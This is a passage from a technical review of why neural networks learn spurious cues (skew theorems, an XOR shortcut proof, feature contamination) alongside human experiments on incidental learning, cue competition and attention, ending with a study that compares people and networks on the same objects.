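Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They observed on MNIST and CIFAR10 that fitting more training examples requires larger weights, and they suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. The conflict examples are few, so small core weights are enough to classify them, and the cue can do much of the work for the rest. Let R be the size of the core weights needed for the conflict examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a cue of size 1, their theorem states that

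1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1.

In the blurred-digit example, R = 0.2, so the theorem places the cue weight between 0.11 and 4. The lower bound is positive only when R is below 0.25, so the theorem guarantees reliance on the cue only when the skew is large. If R is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero and the classifier relies little on the cue.

This could also explain Mulchandani and Kim's result that a line drawn on hard training images created a much stronger association than the same line on easy ones. Suppose the marked images are blurred, with a core value of 0.2, and the unmarked ones are clear, with a core value of 1. The smallest weights are then 1 for the core feature and 0.8 for the mark. If the clear images are marked instead, the blurred ones require a core weight of 5. That weight already classifies the marked images correctly, so the mark gets no weight.

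Nagarajan and colleagues study both skews in tasks they deliberately made easy. The core feature always determines the label, the cue has two values and is independent of the core feature within each class, and the classifier receives the core feature and the cue separately. They show that linear classifiers do not rely on the cue in such tasks if neither skew is present. They acknowledge that real images and nonlinear networks introduce other causes of reliance on the cue.

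### Why a few marked images can be enough

The two skews involve a cue that accompanies most examples. To explain how networks learn a mark that appears on only a handful of images, Yang and colleagues analysed a linear model in which a share γ of one class carries the mark and no other example does. Core values vary randomly around a different average in each class, and the part of the input where the mark appears also contains random noise. Training minimises the squared error.

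Because the model is linear, adding the mark raises its score by the same amount D on every input. Let I be the squared size of the core feature and S that of the mark, and let V_c and V_s be the variances of the noise in each. If γ is small, solving their equations gives

D ≈ V_c/(V_c + I) × k/(1 + k), where k = γS/(2V_s).

S/V_s is the mark's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly the mark stands out from ordinary variation in the same place. The table gives exact values of D for a core feature with I = 1 and V_c = 0.25.

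| Share of the class with the mark | D, signal-to-noise ratio 10 | D, signal-to-noise ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.067 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.167 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.198 |
| 10% | 0.069 | 0.219 |

For the clear mark, most of the increase comes before the share reaches 0.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at γ = 0, although the rise is steep but continuous as long as there is some noise. If the marked corner is black in every other image, V_s is zero and the rise becomes a jump, because even the smallest share of marked images produces an effect of about V_c/(V_c + I), here 0.2. Black pixels add nothing to the network's output, so training on the other images does not reduce the weights on that corner.

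The formula also shows that a rare mark has no effect if the core feature has no noise. V_c is then zero, and so is D, because the core feature leaves no error for the mark to reduce. The model therefore explains how a network learns a mark when the core feature alone leaves some error on the marked images, but not when the core feature already fits those images perfectly.

A penalty of strength λ on large weights replaces V_c with V_c + λ and V_s with V_s + λ. The change to V_s weakens the mark, but the change to V_c leaves more error for the mark to reduce, so the penalty helps only in some conditions. Adding random noise to the inputs usually reduces D but also lowers accuracy in this model.

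Yang and colleagues do not claim that the analysis extends to neural networks. The analysis fits their findings that a few images were enough for networks to learn the mark and that stronger marks had larger effects, but it does not explain why the large convolutional networks failed to learn a small mark that fully connected networks learned easily.

### A theorem for a nonlinear network

A linear model is given the core feature as an input, but a neural network may have to construct it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar) analyses a task in which the core feature is harder to construct than the cue. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive-or rule (XOR). The third number is the cue, which matches the label in all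 but a fraction δ of examples.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training uses new examples at every step and updates both layers of weights together, as in practice.

The theorem applies when d is large and δ is much smaller than 1/ln d, so the share of conflict examples approaches zero as d grows. After about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the cue, the network almost certainly has accuracy close to 100 per cent on congruent examples and close to zero on conflict examples. It has learned the cue instead of the core feature, even though the core feature always predicts the label correctly.

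In the proof, the cue is at first the only number that correlates with the label by itself, since the first two numbers predict the label only together. The weights on the cue therefore grow first, and they grow exponentially. Once the network confidently classifies congruent examples by the cue, those examples have little error left and contribute little to further training. The weights for XOR then grow extremely slowly.

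This is a theorem about shortcuts. If δ stays constant as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations in which the network learns XOR and keeps the cue in separate units, as in the parity experiments, but no proof. They do have a calculation for a single idealised unit. Without the core feature, the cue's contribution to the score settles at ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is the log-odds that the cue alone justifies. The core weight then grows at the rate

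2δ(1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

The table shows how long, in steps multiplied by step size, the core weight takes to overtake the cue weight if it starts at 0.01.

| Share of conflict examples | Growth rate of core weight | Time to overtake the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

These times fit the observation that stronger correlations delay learning of the core feature. But they leave out the effect of the growing core weight on the error, and a real network has many interacting units. There is therefore still no full theory of the case closest to a hidden association, in which a network learns both features from a fixed share of exceptions.

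### Features that do not predict the label at all

A network may learn an irrelevant feature even if the feature is not correlated with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn background features that are independent of the label, although the core features predict the label perfectly.

The effect depends on units that respond to one class more than the other. An example changes a unit's incoming weights only if the unit is active on it. Consider a background feature with an average value of 0.5 in both classes, and a unit that supports the positive class. The update to the unit's background weight is proportional to

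0.5 × (½ × share of positive examples that activate it − ½ × share of negative examples that activate it).

If the unit is active on 99 per cent of positive examples and 1 per cent of negative ones, the update is 0.245, so the background weight grows. In a linear network every unit is active on every example, so both shares are 1 and the update is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks learn almost none of the background in the same task.

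A network with two units shows why the ordinary test does not reveal the background weights. Let c be the core value, +1 or −1, and let b be the background value, which is between 0 and 1 in training. The score is

ReLU(c + b) − ReLU(−c + b).

For a positive example with b = 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. In general, the score is 1 + b for positive examples and −(1 + b) for negative ones, so the network classifies every training and ordinary test example correctly. If b falls to −0.5 in new data, the score for a positive example drops to 0.5. At b = −1, both classes score 0 and the network can no longer tell them apart. The theorem describes the same outcome in a larger network, where the loss is close to zero on ordinary data but substantial when the background values change sign.

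Feature contamination differs from a hidden association. In the two-unit network, a higher background value strengthens whichever answer the core feature supports, without favouring either label. Feature contamination can therefore explain why a network fails on a new kind of background, but not why a particular mark makes it more likely to answer "zero".

The evidence from large networks is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal activity of pretrained ones such as CLIP, which perform well on unfamiliar kinds of images. The copies did about as well as the originals on ordinary test data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations should affect a copy and its original similarly, so something else must cause the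 difference. Feature contamination is a plausible cause, but the originals had also trained on much more varied images, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### When removing a cue lowers accuracy

Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing a spurious cue can increase errors even when the core features fully determine the label. Their theory concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, where the data leave some weights undetermined.

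Suppose that the correct output is z₁ + z₂, but z₂ is zero in every training example. The cue is z₁ + 0.5z₂, so it adds no information beyond the core features z₁ and z₂. In training, the cue equals z₁, and gradient descent starting from zero weights gives each a weight of 0.5 and z₂ no weight. On a new input with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct output is 2. The model with the cue predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, whereas a model trained without the cue predicts 1. The cue helps here because it contains some information about z₂, which the model has not learned to use directly.

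If the cue is z₁ − 0.5z₂ instead, the same calculation gives 0.75, and removing the cue helps. The training data are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether removing the cue will help. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if the cue depends on the core features, which their own analysis rules out. Many natural cues do depend on them, and this may be one reason Stojnić and colleagues lost some accuracy when they removed image-processing traces.

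### The size of the training steps

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that networks trained with larger step sizes relied less on spurious cues, across a range of data sets and types of network. This does not follow from the two-feature derivation, in which every step size that lets training converge leads to the same weights. A larger step size speeds up the ratio's slow decline under a statistical skew, but in the exponential-loss example, a tenfold increase lowers the ratio only from 0.30 to 0.23 after the same number of steps.

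The 2025 paper links the effect to confident mistakes on conflict examples. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the next step is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. Suppose a network uses only the cue and is trained on 99 congruent examples and 1 conflict example. If the cue makes it 90 per cent confident, the congruent examples have a total influence of 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 and the conflict example has 0.9, so training strengthens the network's reliance on the cue. If it is 99.9 per cent confident, the totals are about 0.1 and 1, so the conflict example has more influence and training weakens that reliance.

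The balance changes at 99 per cent confidence, or log-odds of 4.6, which is also where the cue settles in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation. Small steps approach this level gradually, while large steps may overshoot it and so give the conflict examples more influence. This mechanism is possible but unproven. It requires conflict examples in the training set, so it gives no reason to expect larger steps to remove a mark that appears on three training images and never conflicts with their label.

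### Which observations the theories explain

| Theory | Observations it helps explain | Observations it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature derivation | Greater reliance on larger cues; associations with no loss of accuracy | Cues that persist despite exceptions |
| Statistical skew | Strong cues that remain after the core feature is learned | The greater effect of marks on hard images |
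| Geometric skew | The greater effect of marks on hard images; reliance on the cue after long training | Why some features are harder for a network to extract |
| Yang and colleagues' linear model | Associations from a few marked images; larger effects of stronger marks | Differences between types of network |
| XOR theorem | Simple cues that block or delay a more complex core feature | Learning of both features, except in simulations |
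| Feature contamination | Failures when an uncorrelated background changes | A link between a cue and one label |
| Khani and Liang's analysis | Lower accuracy after removal of a cue | Which natural cues are safe to remove |

None of these theories explains Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can make a predictive feature less readable than it was in the untrained network. In the two-feature derivation, competition only stops a weight from growing. A theory of suppression would also need to explain how training several layers can discard information that random weights had preserved.

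## Human experiments on learned irrelevant cues

People also learn cues they do not need. In a typical experiment, a person does an easy task, such as naming the colour of a printed word, while an irrelevant property accompanies some answers more often than it would by chance. People get most answers right whether or not the cue matches the correct answer, so psychologists usually measure how long each answer takes.

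### Why psychologists measure reaction times

In many psychological models of decisions, evidence for an answer builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. Suppose the core feature adds 4 units of evidence per second and a learned cue adds or subtracts 1, as in the two-digit network, and the threshold is 1.5 units. The person answers a congruent example after 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 seconds and a conflict example after 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 seconds. Both answers are correct, but the second takes 200 milliseconds (ms) longer. This difference is a reaction-time congruency effect:

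congruency effect = average time on conflict examples − average time on congruent examples.

It corresponds roughly to the change in a network's log-odds. Effects in real experiments are much smaller than in this example, mostly between 10 and 70 ms. Response times vary by hundreds of milliseconds from trial to trial, so researchers average over thousands of responses.

People can also answer faster by being less careful, so researchers check accuracy as well as speed. If people were faster on congruent examples but made more mistakes on them, the effect might only reflect haste. The congruency effect also does not show whether the cue speeds up congruent answers, slows down conflicting ones, or both. Researchers need a neutral cue to tell which.

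### Letters that people try to ignore

In a flanker task, a person presses one key for some target letters and another key for others, while ignoring the letters on either side. The flanking letters are usually possible targets themselves, so the instructions already connect them with a key. In 1987, Miller introduced correlated flankers, which are never targets but each appear more often with the targets for one key. People can connect a correlated flanker with that key only by learning the correlation.

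Schmidt and Dark (1998), in *Attentional processing of "unattended" flankers*, used this design with 48 students in their first experiment and 26 in their second. Each flanker appeared with its usual response on 80 per cent of the main trials. The first experiment compared trials that had the same letter on both sides of the target with trials that had two different letters predicting the same response. The table gives average response times for correct answers.

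| Experiment | Congruent | Conflict | Difference | Accuracy, congruent and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, identical flankers | 515 ms | 527 ms | 12 ms | 98% and 98% |
| 1, different flankers | 505 ms | 521 ms | 16 ms | 97% and 97% |
| 2 | 551 ms | 561 ms | 10 ms | 97% and 97% |
| 3 | 508 ms | 521 ms | 13 ms | 96% and 95% |

These results closely resemble a hidden association, because the flankers changed how fast the students answered but barely changed their accuracy. The researchers replaced a few students who made many errors, so the high accuracy was partly a result of selection. Each congruent display also appeared about four times as often as each conflict display, so some of the difference in speed might come from recognising a whole row of familiar letters.

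Cosman, Mordkoff and Vecera (2016), in *Stimulus Recognition Occurs Under High Perceptual Load*, avoided this problem by removing the correlation before the test. Their participants first completed 288 trials in which each flanker appeared with its usual response 83 per cent of the time. In the next 96 trials, each flanker appeared equally often with every target. Fifteen people searched for the target among identical letters, which was easy, and another 15 searched among varied letters, which was hard. The congruency effect was 31 ms in the easy search and 28 ms in the hard one.

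Accuracy averaged 91 per cent in the easy search and 85 per cent in the hard one, with no detectable difference between congruent and conflict displays. With 30 people, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The results are still good evidence that people can learn to link an irrelevant letter with a response, and that the link can affect their speed for a while after it stops being useful.

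#### Whether people know what they have learned

In Miller's study, people showed the effect but recalled only 15 to 21 per cent of the flankers. Schmidt and Dark suspected that Miller's participants had been reluctant to name letters they were supposed to ignore. They asked their own students to name four flankers even if unsure, and those in the first experiment got more than 70 per cent right, compared with 18 per cent expected from guessing. But the students could not reliably say which flankers went with which response.

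The second experiment also included a test like the cue-only tests of networks. The students saw the flankers with no target between them, but believed that a target had flashed by too quickly to see. They chose the response that usually went with the flankers 56 per cent of the time, which fell just short of differing significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance. A cue can therefore measurably change how fast people answer and still be too weak to produce that answer reliably by itself.

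Correlated flankers can also appear in an experiment by accident. *Coupling between statistical learning and interference suppression* (2026) acknowledges that its participants may have learned such a link, because each target direction had only one conflicting arrangement of flankers. This is the same kind of mistake as taking all the pictures of one class with the same camera.

### Words and colours

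In the colour–word task, which James Schmidt and co-workers introduced in 2007, people respond to the print colour of a word and ignore the word itself. The words' meanings are unrelated to colour, but "move" might appear mostly in blue and "sent" mostly in green. *Incidental learning of simple stimulus-response associations* (Schmidt, 2021) reviews the research and reports that people respond faster and more accurately when a word appears in its usual colour.

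The word predicts the answer, but people do not need it because they can see the colour, just as a network does not need the square to recognise a clear zero. The association also affects accuracy, so it is not completely hidden. Schmidt, De Houwer and Besner (2010) point out that most studies of how people learn such correlations ask them to judge afterwards how strong the correlations were. The colour–word task does not ask for this judgement, so it can detect learning that people might not report.

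*Contingency Learning Tracks with Stimulus-Response Proportion* examined whether a word slows the wrong response as well as speeding up the expected one. One experiment used new words as a neutral baseline and found no evidence that the responses people had learned for a word competed with each other. In the two-digit network, by contrast, the cue helps one answer exactly as much as it hurts the other.

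To study longer training, Schmidt, De Houwer and Moors (2020), in *Learning Habits*, trained people on one set of words in two sessions a day apart and introduced new sets along the way. People responded faster overall to the words they had practised longest. The faster responses may partly reflect familiarity with the words, so they do not by themselves show that the link between word and colour had strengthened.

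### Cues that guide a search

Contextual-cueing experiments test whether people learn that part of a scene predicts where to look. In Chun and Jiang's original version, people search for a letter T among many Ls and report which way the T is turned. Half of the arrangements of Ls recur throughout the experiment, and each of these always has the T in its own fixed place. People gradually get faster at finding the T in these arrangements, although the arrangement does not predict which way the T is turned.

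Tavera and Haider (2024) adapted this design in *The role of selective attention in implicit learning* to compare a relevant cue with an irrelevant one. Their participants searched for a letter F among 15 other letters and reported whether its second bar was short or long. The positions of the other letters changed on every trial. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the other letters had six possible shapes. Three always accompanied a target in a particular location, while the other three did not predict its location. The shapes were relevant to the task because people had to tell the F from the surrounding letters.

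In the second experiment, the surrounding letters all had the same shape, and their colour predicted the location instead. People still learned this cue, although colour was irrelevant both to finding the F and to judging its bar. Over 15 blocks of 48 trials, their advantage with predictive colours over unpredictive ones grew by an average of 6.7 ms per block, compared with 4.1 ms per block for shape in the first experiment. The researchers excluded data from one of the 30 participants in the colour experiment, who made too many errors.

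In the first block, people were slower with the predictive colours than with the others, before they could have learned much, and this made the later improvement look larger. When Tavera and Haider removed that block, the advantage for predictive colours still grew by 5.8 ms per block, so the early difference does not explain the learning.

Accuracy was about 95 per cent in both experiments, but this figure combines predictive and unpredictive displays, so it does not show that the cue left accuracy unchanged. The colour also predicted the target's location rather than the correct key, so learning it differs from learning to link a cue to a label. The colour may be more like a cue that changes a network's internal activity and helps it process the core feature.

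At the end, people saw displays without a target and guessed where it would have been. They were right 27 per cent of the time for predictive shapes and 30 per cent for predictive colours, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance, and were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. This suggests that they had little conscious knowledge of the cues. However, Tavera and Haider cite work by Vadillo and colleagues that questions such conclusions, because the awareness tests are often insensitive and the samples small.

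### An irrelevant stimulus without an association

In *Is Task-Irrelevant Learning Really Task-Irrelevant?*, Seitz and Watanabe (2008) found that people can become better at perceiving an irrelevant stimulus without linking it to an answer. Seven people watched a rapid stream of ten characters and reported any digits in it. Moving dots surrounded the characters, and 5 per cent of them moved in the same direction. One direction usually appeared with a particular pair of digits, another with other pairs, and a third with streams that had no digits. Each of these associations held on 83 per cent of trials.

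Training lasted 17 days, with 1,000 trials a day. People became better at identifying the two directions that had accompanied digits than directions they had not seen in training. But when the researchers broke the usual pairings on some trials, the direction made no significant difference to how well people reported the digits. People improved most on the direction that accompanied varying digits, even though it did not predict a particular response.

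This is a human counterpart of the distinction between encoding a cue and using it. But the evidence against an association is limited. The study had only seven participants, and a computer fault destroyed the first seven days of training data for four of them. The researchers also compared how well people reported the digits, not how quickly they responded, so a 10 ms flanker effect would not appear. Seitz and Watanabe say that they cannot rule out subtle associations, but that any would be small and slow to develop.

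### Irrelevant features that acquire value

In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) studied a feature that, unlike the cues in the experiments described above, predicted nothing, and they told participants so. They ran four preregistered experiments with 504, 158, 195 and 319 participants, and re-analysed earlier data from 50 people.

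In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two coloured options and sometimes won a coin. The chance of winning depended on the colour and drifted slowly over time. The computer randomly placed one option on the left and the other on the right. Half of the participants received plain instructions. The others heard a story in which a wizard buys leaves of certain colours, and the wind decides on which side each leaf lands. Everyone had to pass a quiz about the rules before starting.

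The researchers looked at trials on which neither of the previous two colours was available, so the last result should not have affected the choice. With the story, people chose the same side again 47 per cent of the time after a win and 44 per cent after a loss. With plain instructions, the figures were 48 and 43 per cent. People therefore gave some credit for a win to the side they had chosen, even though they knew the side did not matter.

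To measure how much this affected choices, Ben-Artzi and colleagues fitted a model in which people learn separate values for colours and sides. It combines them as

value of an option = w × value of its colour + (1 − w) × value of its side,

where w is 1 for someone who ignores the side. The estimates were 0.94 with the story and 0.87 without it. As w cannot exceed 1, an estimate slightly below 1 would be weak evidence on its own. But the model also predicted new choices better than one with w fixed at 1, and the repeated choices of a side support the same conclusion without any model.

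With a weight of 0.94 on colour and 0.06 on side, the better option usually still has the higher combined value. Suppose the left option has a colour value of 0.60 and the right option has 0.50, while the left and right sides have values of 0.30 and 0.70 from recent luck. The combined values are then 0.58 for the left option and 0.51 for the right. If the colour values are instead 0.55 and 0.53, the combined values are 0.535 and 0.540, so the worse option has the higher value, much as the square could outweigh a blurred digit.

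Such close choices were common enough for the effect to matter. People with lower w chose the better option less often, with a correlation of 0.41 between w and accuracy in the first experiment. Some people may have been less careful overall, which could lower both w and accuracy. However, simulated participants showed a similar correlation of 0.48, which supports the view that learning about the side itself lowered accuracy.

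The effect persisted with practice. In the second experiment, people did 200 trials on each of three consecutive days, and the estimates of w were 0.89, 0.88 and 0.83. The tendency to return to a side after a win was stronger on the third day than on the first.

The third experiment reversed the roles, so that location determined the chance of winning and colour was irrelevant, and people learned about colour. They needed to look at the colours to see which locations were available, so colour was irrelevant only to the reward. The fourth experiment tested whether people had merely connected the irrelevant feature with the coin because they saw the two together. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for this, with location as the irrelevant feature for 129 people and colour for 190. People with lower working-memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using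 it, learned more about the irrelevant feature.

### Competition between cues

When two cues predict the same outcome, learning about one can reduce learning about the other. Psychologists call this cue competition and distinguish two forms. In overshadowing, which *Cue Competition in Human Incidental Learning* describes as a paradigmatic example, a person or animal learns less about a cue that always appears with another than about one that appears alone. In blocking, which Kamin reported in 1968, they learn less about a cue added to one that already predicts the outcome, because the added cue gives no new information.

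#### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, from 1972, explains both effects by assuming that all the cues on a trial share one prediction error. If V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, the rule changes it after each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the strength of the outcome, ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all cues present, α measures how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.

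Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.4 for a shape and 0.2 for a colour. Both strengths start at zero, and both cues appear on every trial. On the first trial, the error is 1, so the shape gains 0.4 and the colour gains 0.2. Their combined prediction is now 0.6, so the error on the second trial is 0.4. The shape then gains 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the colour gains 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, bringing them to 0.56 and 0.28. With further training, they approach 0.67 and 0.33.

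The table shows how much the colour gains in this case and in two others.

| Training | Colour after trial 1 | Colour after trial 2 | Colour after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Colour and shape together (overshadowing) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Colour and shape together, after the shape alone has reached 1 (blocking) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the form of gradient descent on the squared error ½(λ − ΣV)². Increasing the strength of any cue that is present reduces this error at the rate λ − ΣV, and multiplying that rate by a step size of αβ gives the rule's change in strength. The two-feature derivation has the same structure, except that one cue is larger rather than more noticeable. Whether cues compete this way in human learning is an empirical question.

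#### When people show cue competition

Trabasso and Bower studied duplicate cues in the 1960s by teaching people to sort figures that they could classify by either of two features. When they tested the features separately, they found that many people had learned only one. The cues therefore competed more strongly than the rule predicts, since under the rule people would learn something about both. Group averages can hide this competition. If half of a group learns only the colour and the other half learns only the shape, the group as a whole appears to have learned something about both.

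Bott, Hoffman and Murphy (2007) found that blocking depends on the kind of task. It was difficult to produce when people learned categories, because they picked up a wide range of features, but it was robust when people used the same materials to predict an outcome. People learning a category may want to know more about its members than they need to sort them.

Intentions also seem to matter in the colour–word task. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, used words and shapes as cues to the colour people had to identify. They found neither overshadowing nor blocking when people were just doing the colour task, but found both when people were told to learn the relationships. This suggests that cue competition may result partly from reasoning. For example, people may decide that a new cue is uninformative because they already know what predicts the outcome.

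*Cue Competition in Human Associative Learning* reports the opposite result from another incidental task. A colour and a sequence of earlier trials each predicted the next response. People who had both cues did at least as well in training as people who had one. When the researchers tested the cues separately, the two-cue group's performance fell markedly relative to that of the group trained on colour alone. The researchers interpret this as overshadowing. Losing a familiar cue may instead have disrupted people's responses, even if they had fully learned the remaining one.

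#### Duplicate colour and shape in a visual search

Tavera and Haider's third experiment also tested for overshadowing. They analysed data from 58 people, who did the search task with letters whose shape and colour both predicted the target's location. After training, participants did one block with only the colours and one with only the shapes. The table compares all three experiments. The average advantage comes from the researchers' simplest model, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is calculated from their separate model of how the advantage grew during training.

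| Displays | Average advantage of predictive cues | Advantage in the last training block |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, shape | 20 ms (8 to 33) | 54 ms |
| Experiment 2, colour | 24 ms (11 to 36) | 68 ms |
| Experiment 3, both cues | 70 ms (37 to 103) | 64 ms |
| Experiment 3, later test of colour | 32 ms (1 to 63) | – |
| Experiment 3, later test of shape | 24 ms (−9 to 57) | – |

Tavera and Haider conclude that people learned both cues and that the effects roughly added up. The average advantages fit this account, since the single-cue advantages of 32 and 24 add up to 56, not far from the 70 for both cues. The last column doesn't fit it, because by the end of training two cues gave about the same advantage as one. Two cues may have helped people learn sooner without increasing the eventual benefit, perhaps because there is a limit to how much time people can save by knowing where to look.

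The separate tests do not show whether overshadowing occurred. If each cue had lost half its effect, the advantages would have been about 12 ms for colour and 10 ms for shape, both within the confidence intervals. The researchers also compared the two effects for each participant to see whether some people had learned only the colour and others only the shape. Most differences were near zero, but each single-cue block had only 48 trials, half with predictive cues. The uncertainty in one person's effect is therefore probably on the order of 100 ms, which is too large to distinguish a person who learned both cues from one who learned only one.

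### Attention and irrelevant cues

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats every cue present as available for learning, but people choose what to look at. Tavera and Haider describe several experiments in which people attended to items of one colour and ignored items of another. People generally learned patterns only among the items they attended to. In one case, however, patterns in the ignored colour helped people learn a later task, even though they had at first shown no sign of learning those patterns. Attention may therefore sometimes limit whether people use what they have learned, rather than whether they learn it.

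The correlated-flanker results also suggest that people can sometimes learn about things they ignore. Cosman and colleagues' hard search was meant to use up people's attention. Ordinary flankers had no effect during it, but correlated flankers did. Tavera and Haider's experiment is a less severe test, because its colours belonged to letters that people had to examine. The relevant cue was also always shape and the irrelevant one always colour, so a difference in how easily people learn shapes and colours could have masked an effect of relevance.

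People learn some kinds of feature more readily than others. In Zhou, Fu and colleagues' *Which Matters More in Incidental Category Learning* (2019), 39 students rated how much they liked cartoon animals, without knowing that the animals belonged to a category. When three shapes defined the category, the students later identified new members with 70 per cent accuracy. When colours and a texture defined it, accuracy was 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This resembles the effect of availability in networks, although bolder colours or less distinctive shapes might change which features people learn more readily.

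#### Eye movements

Eye-tracking shows that people gradually look less at features they do not need. In *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization*, McColeman, Barnes and colleagues (2014) examined ten experiments on category learning, nine that tracked eye movements and one that tracked mouse movements. In the first, 19 students learned to sort pictures of imaginary microorganisms into four species. Each picture had three widely separated features, two of which determined the species. As the students learned to sort the pictures, they looked at them more efficiently.

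People can stop looking at an irrelevant cue, which a standard image classifier cannot do. They then take in less information about the cue and have less opportunity to connect it with an answer. This protects them less when the cue overlaps with the core feature or lies close to it, like the letters beside the target in a flanker task.

McColeman and colleagues note that people keep changing where they look well after they stop making mistakes. They regard this as a problem for models in which errors drive changes in attention. The evidence is less decisive than it appears, because the error in these models is continuous. In the worked example, the cues predict 0.84 of the outcome after two trials, which might be enough for a correct answer but leaves an error of 0.16. A person could likewise keep learning after the last visible mistake, just as training can keep changing a network that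 already classifies every example correctly. McColeman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot directly observe this internal error in people.

#### Children and adults

Young children are less selective than adults, which can make them better at remembering irrelevant features. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017) showed four- and five-year-olds and adults pairs of shapes and directed their attention to one shape in each pair. The adults were better at noticing changes in that shape, but the children were better at noticing them in the other one. The same participants then searched for pictures with a particular feature. In a later memory test, the children remembered the features irrelevant to the search better than the adults did.

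Selective attention thus helps adults with their current task, but they miss information that might be useful later. These experiments tested whether people noticed and remembered irrelevant features, which is closer to encoding a cue than to using it. Children who remember more of these features may also learn more links between them and the answers, but testing this would require features that correlate with the answers, as in the flanker and colour–word tasks.

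## Experiments that compare people and networks directly

The flanker and colour–word experiments used different tasks, cues and measures from the experiments on networks, so they cannot show whether people and networks learn the same cues from the same pictures. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and networks on the same artificial objects. People mostly learned the objects' shapes and overlooked several other cues that predicted the category at least as well, whereas networks relied mainly on those cues.

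### Shape against other cues

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight segments. Each of the five categories of object had its own arrangement of segments, which Malhotra and colleagues call its shape. A second cue predicted the category too. Depending on the experiment, this cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

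Each of these four experiments had two versions, with 25 people in each. In the equal version, shape and cue both predicted the category on every training image. In the unequal version, the cue still predicted it on every image, but a fifth of the training images had randomly scattered segments and therefore no shape. Either feature was enough to identify the category, so calling one of them spurious would be arbitrary.

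Each person classified 300 training images, shown for one second each, and found out after every answer whether it was right. After every 60 training images, they classified 40 new ones without feedback, ten of each kind in the table. The table shows the expected accuracy of people who had learned shape, the cue or both. On conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape.

| Test images | Learned shape | Learned the cue | Learned both |
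|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and cue agree | High | High | High |
| Shape and cue conflict | High | Low | Medium |
| Shape only | High | Low | High |
| Cue only | Low | High | High |

In the last test of the equal version, people's average accuracy when shape and cue agreed ranged from 70 per cent in the patch experiment to 89 per cent in the whole-colour experiment. Guessing would give 20 per cent. With only the cue, they scored 20 to 24 per cent for the patch, segment and size cues, and 18 to 24 per cent in the unequal version, even though the cue was more predictive than shape there. For these three cues, accuracy was not significantly lower when the cue conflicted with the shape.

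Many people learned only the colour of the whole object. In the equal version, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. In the unequal version, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone learned both cues, much as Trabasso and Bower had found with duplicate cues in the 1960s.

The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In the equal version, it was accurate with only the cue and favoured the cue when the two features conflicted. It had also learned something about shape in three of the four experiments. In the unequal version, it relied almost entirely on the cue. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a network trained from scratch behaved similarly. A statistical model with no prior preferences learned both features in every experiment, so neither people nor networks used all the information available.

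In the unequal version, shape was sometimes missing but never indicated the wrong category, so this version does not show that people trusted an unreliable feature. A person who used only shape, and guessed when it was missing, could get 84 per cent of the training images right.

### Why people missed the cues

Malhotra and colleagues next removed shape and trained groups of ten people on 500 images with a single cue. People's accuracy on new images was 98.7 per cent for the colour of the whole object, 52.4 per cent for patch size, 21.5 per cent for segment colour and 17.5 per cent for the single patch. The network learned all four cues.

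Competition from shape therefore cannot fully explain why people missed the patch and segment cues. It may explain the result for patch size, which people learned when it was the only cue but not when shape was also present. This looks like overshadowing, although the group without shape also had 200 more training images.

In another experiment, the researchers told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money. People still performed at chance with the patch and segment cues. The patches were visible enough, since people in a pilot study could point to where a particular patch had been.

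Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people find these cues hard to learn because of the mental work needed to connect them with categories. To learn which segment colour matters, a person might have to remember all five colours in each image and compare them with those in earlier images of the same category. That could exceed the capacity of visual short-term memory, whereas a network has no comparable limit. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test whether people with better visual memory learned more.

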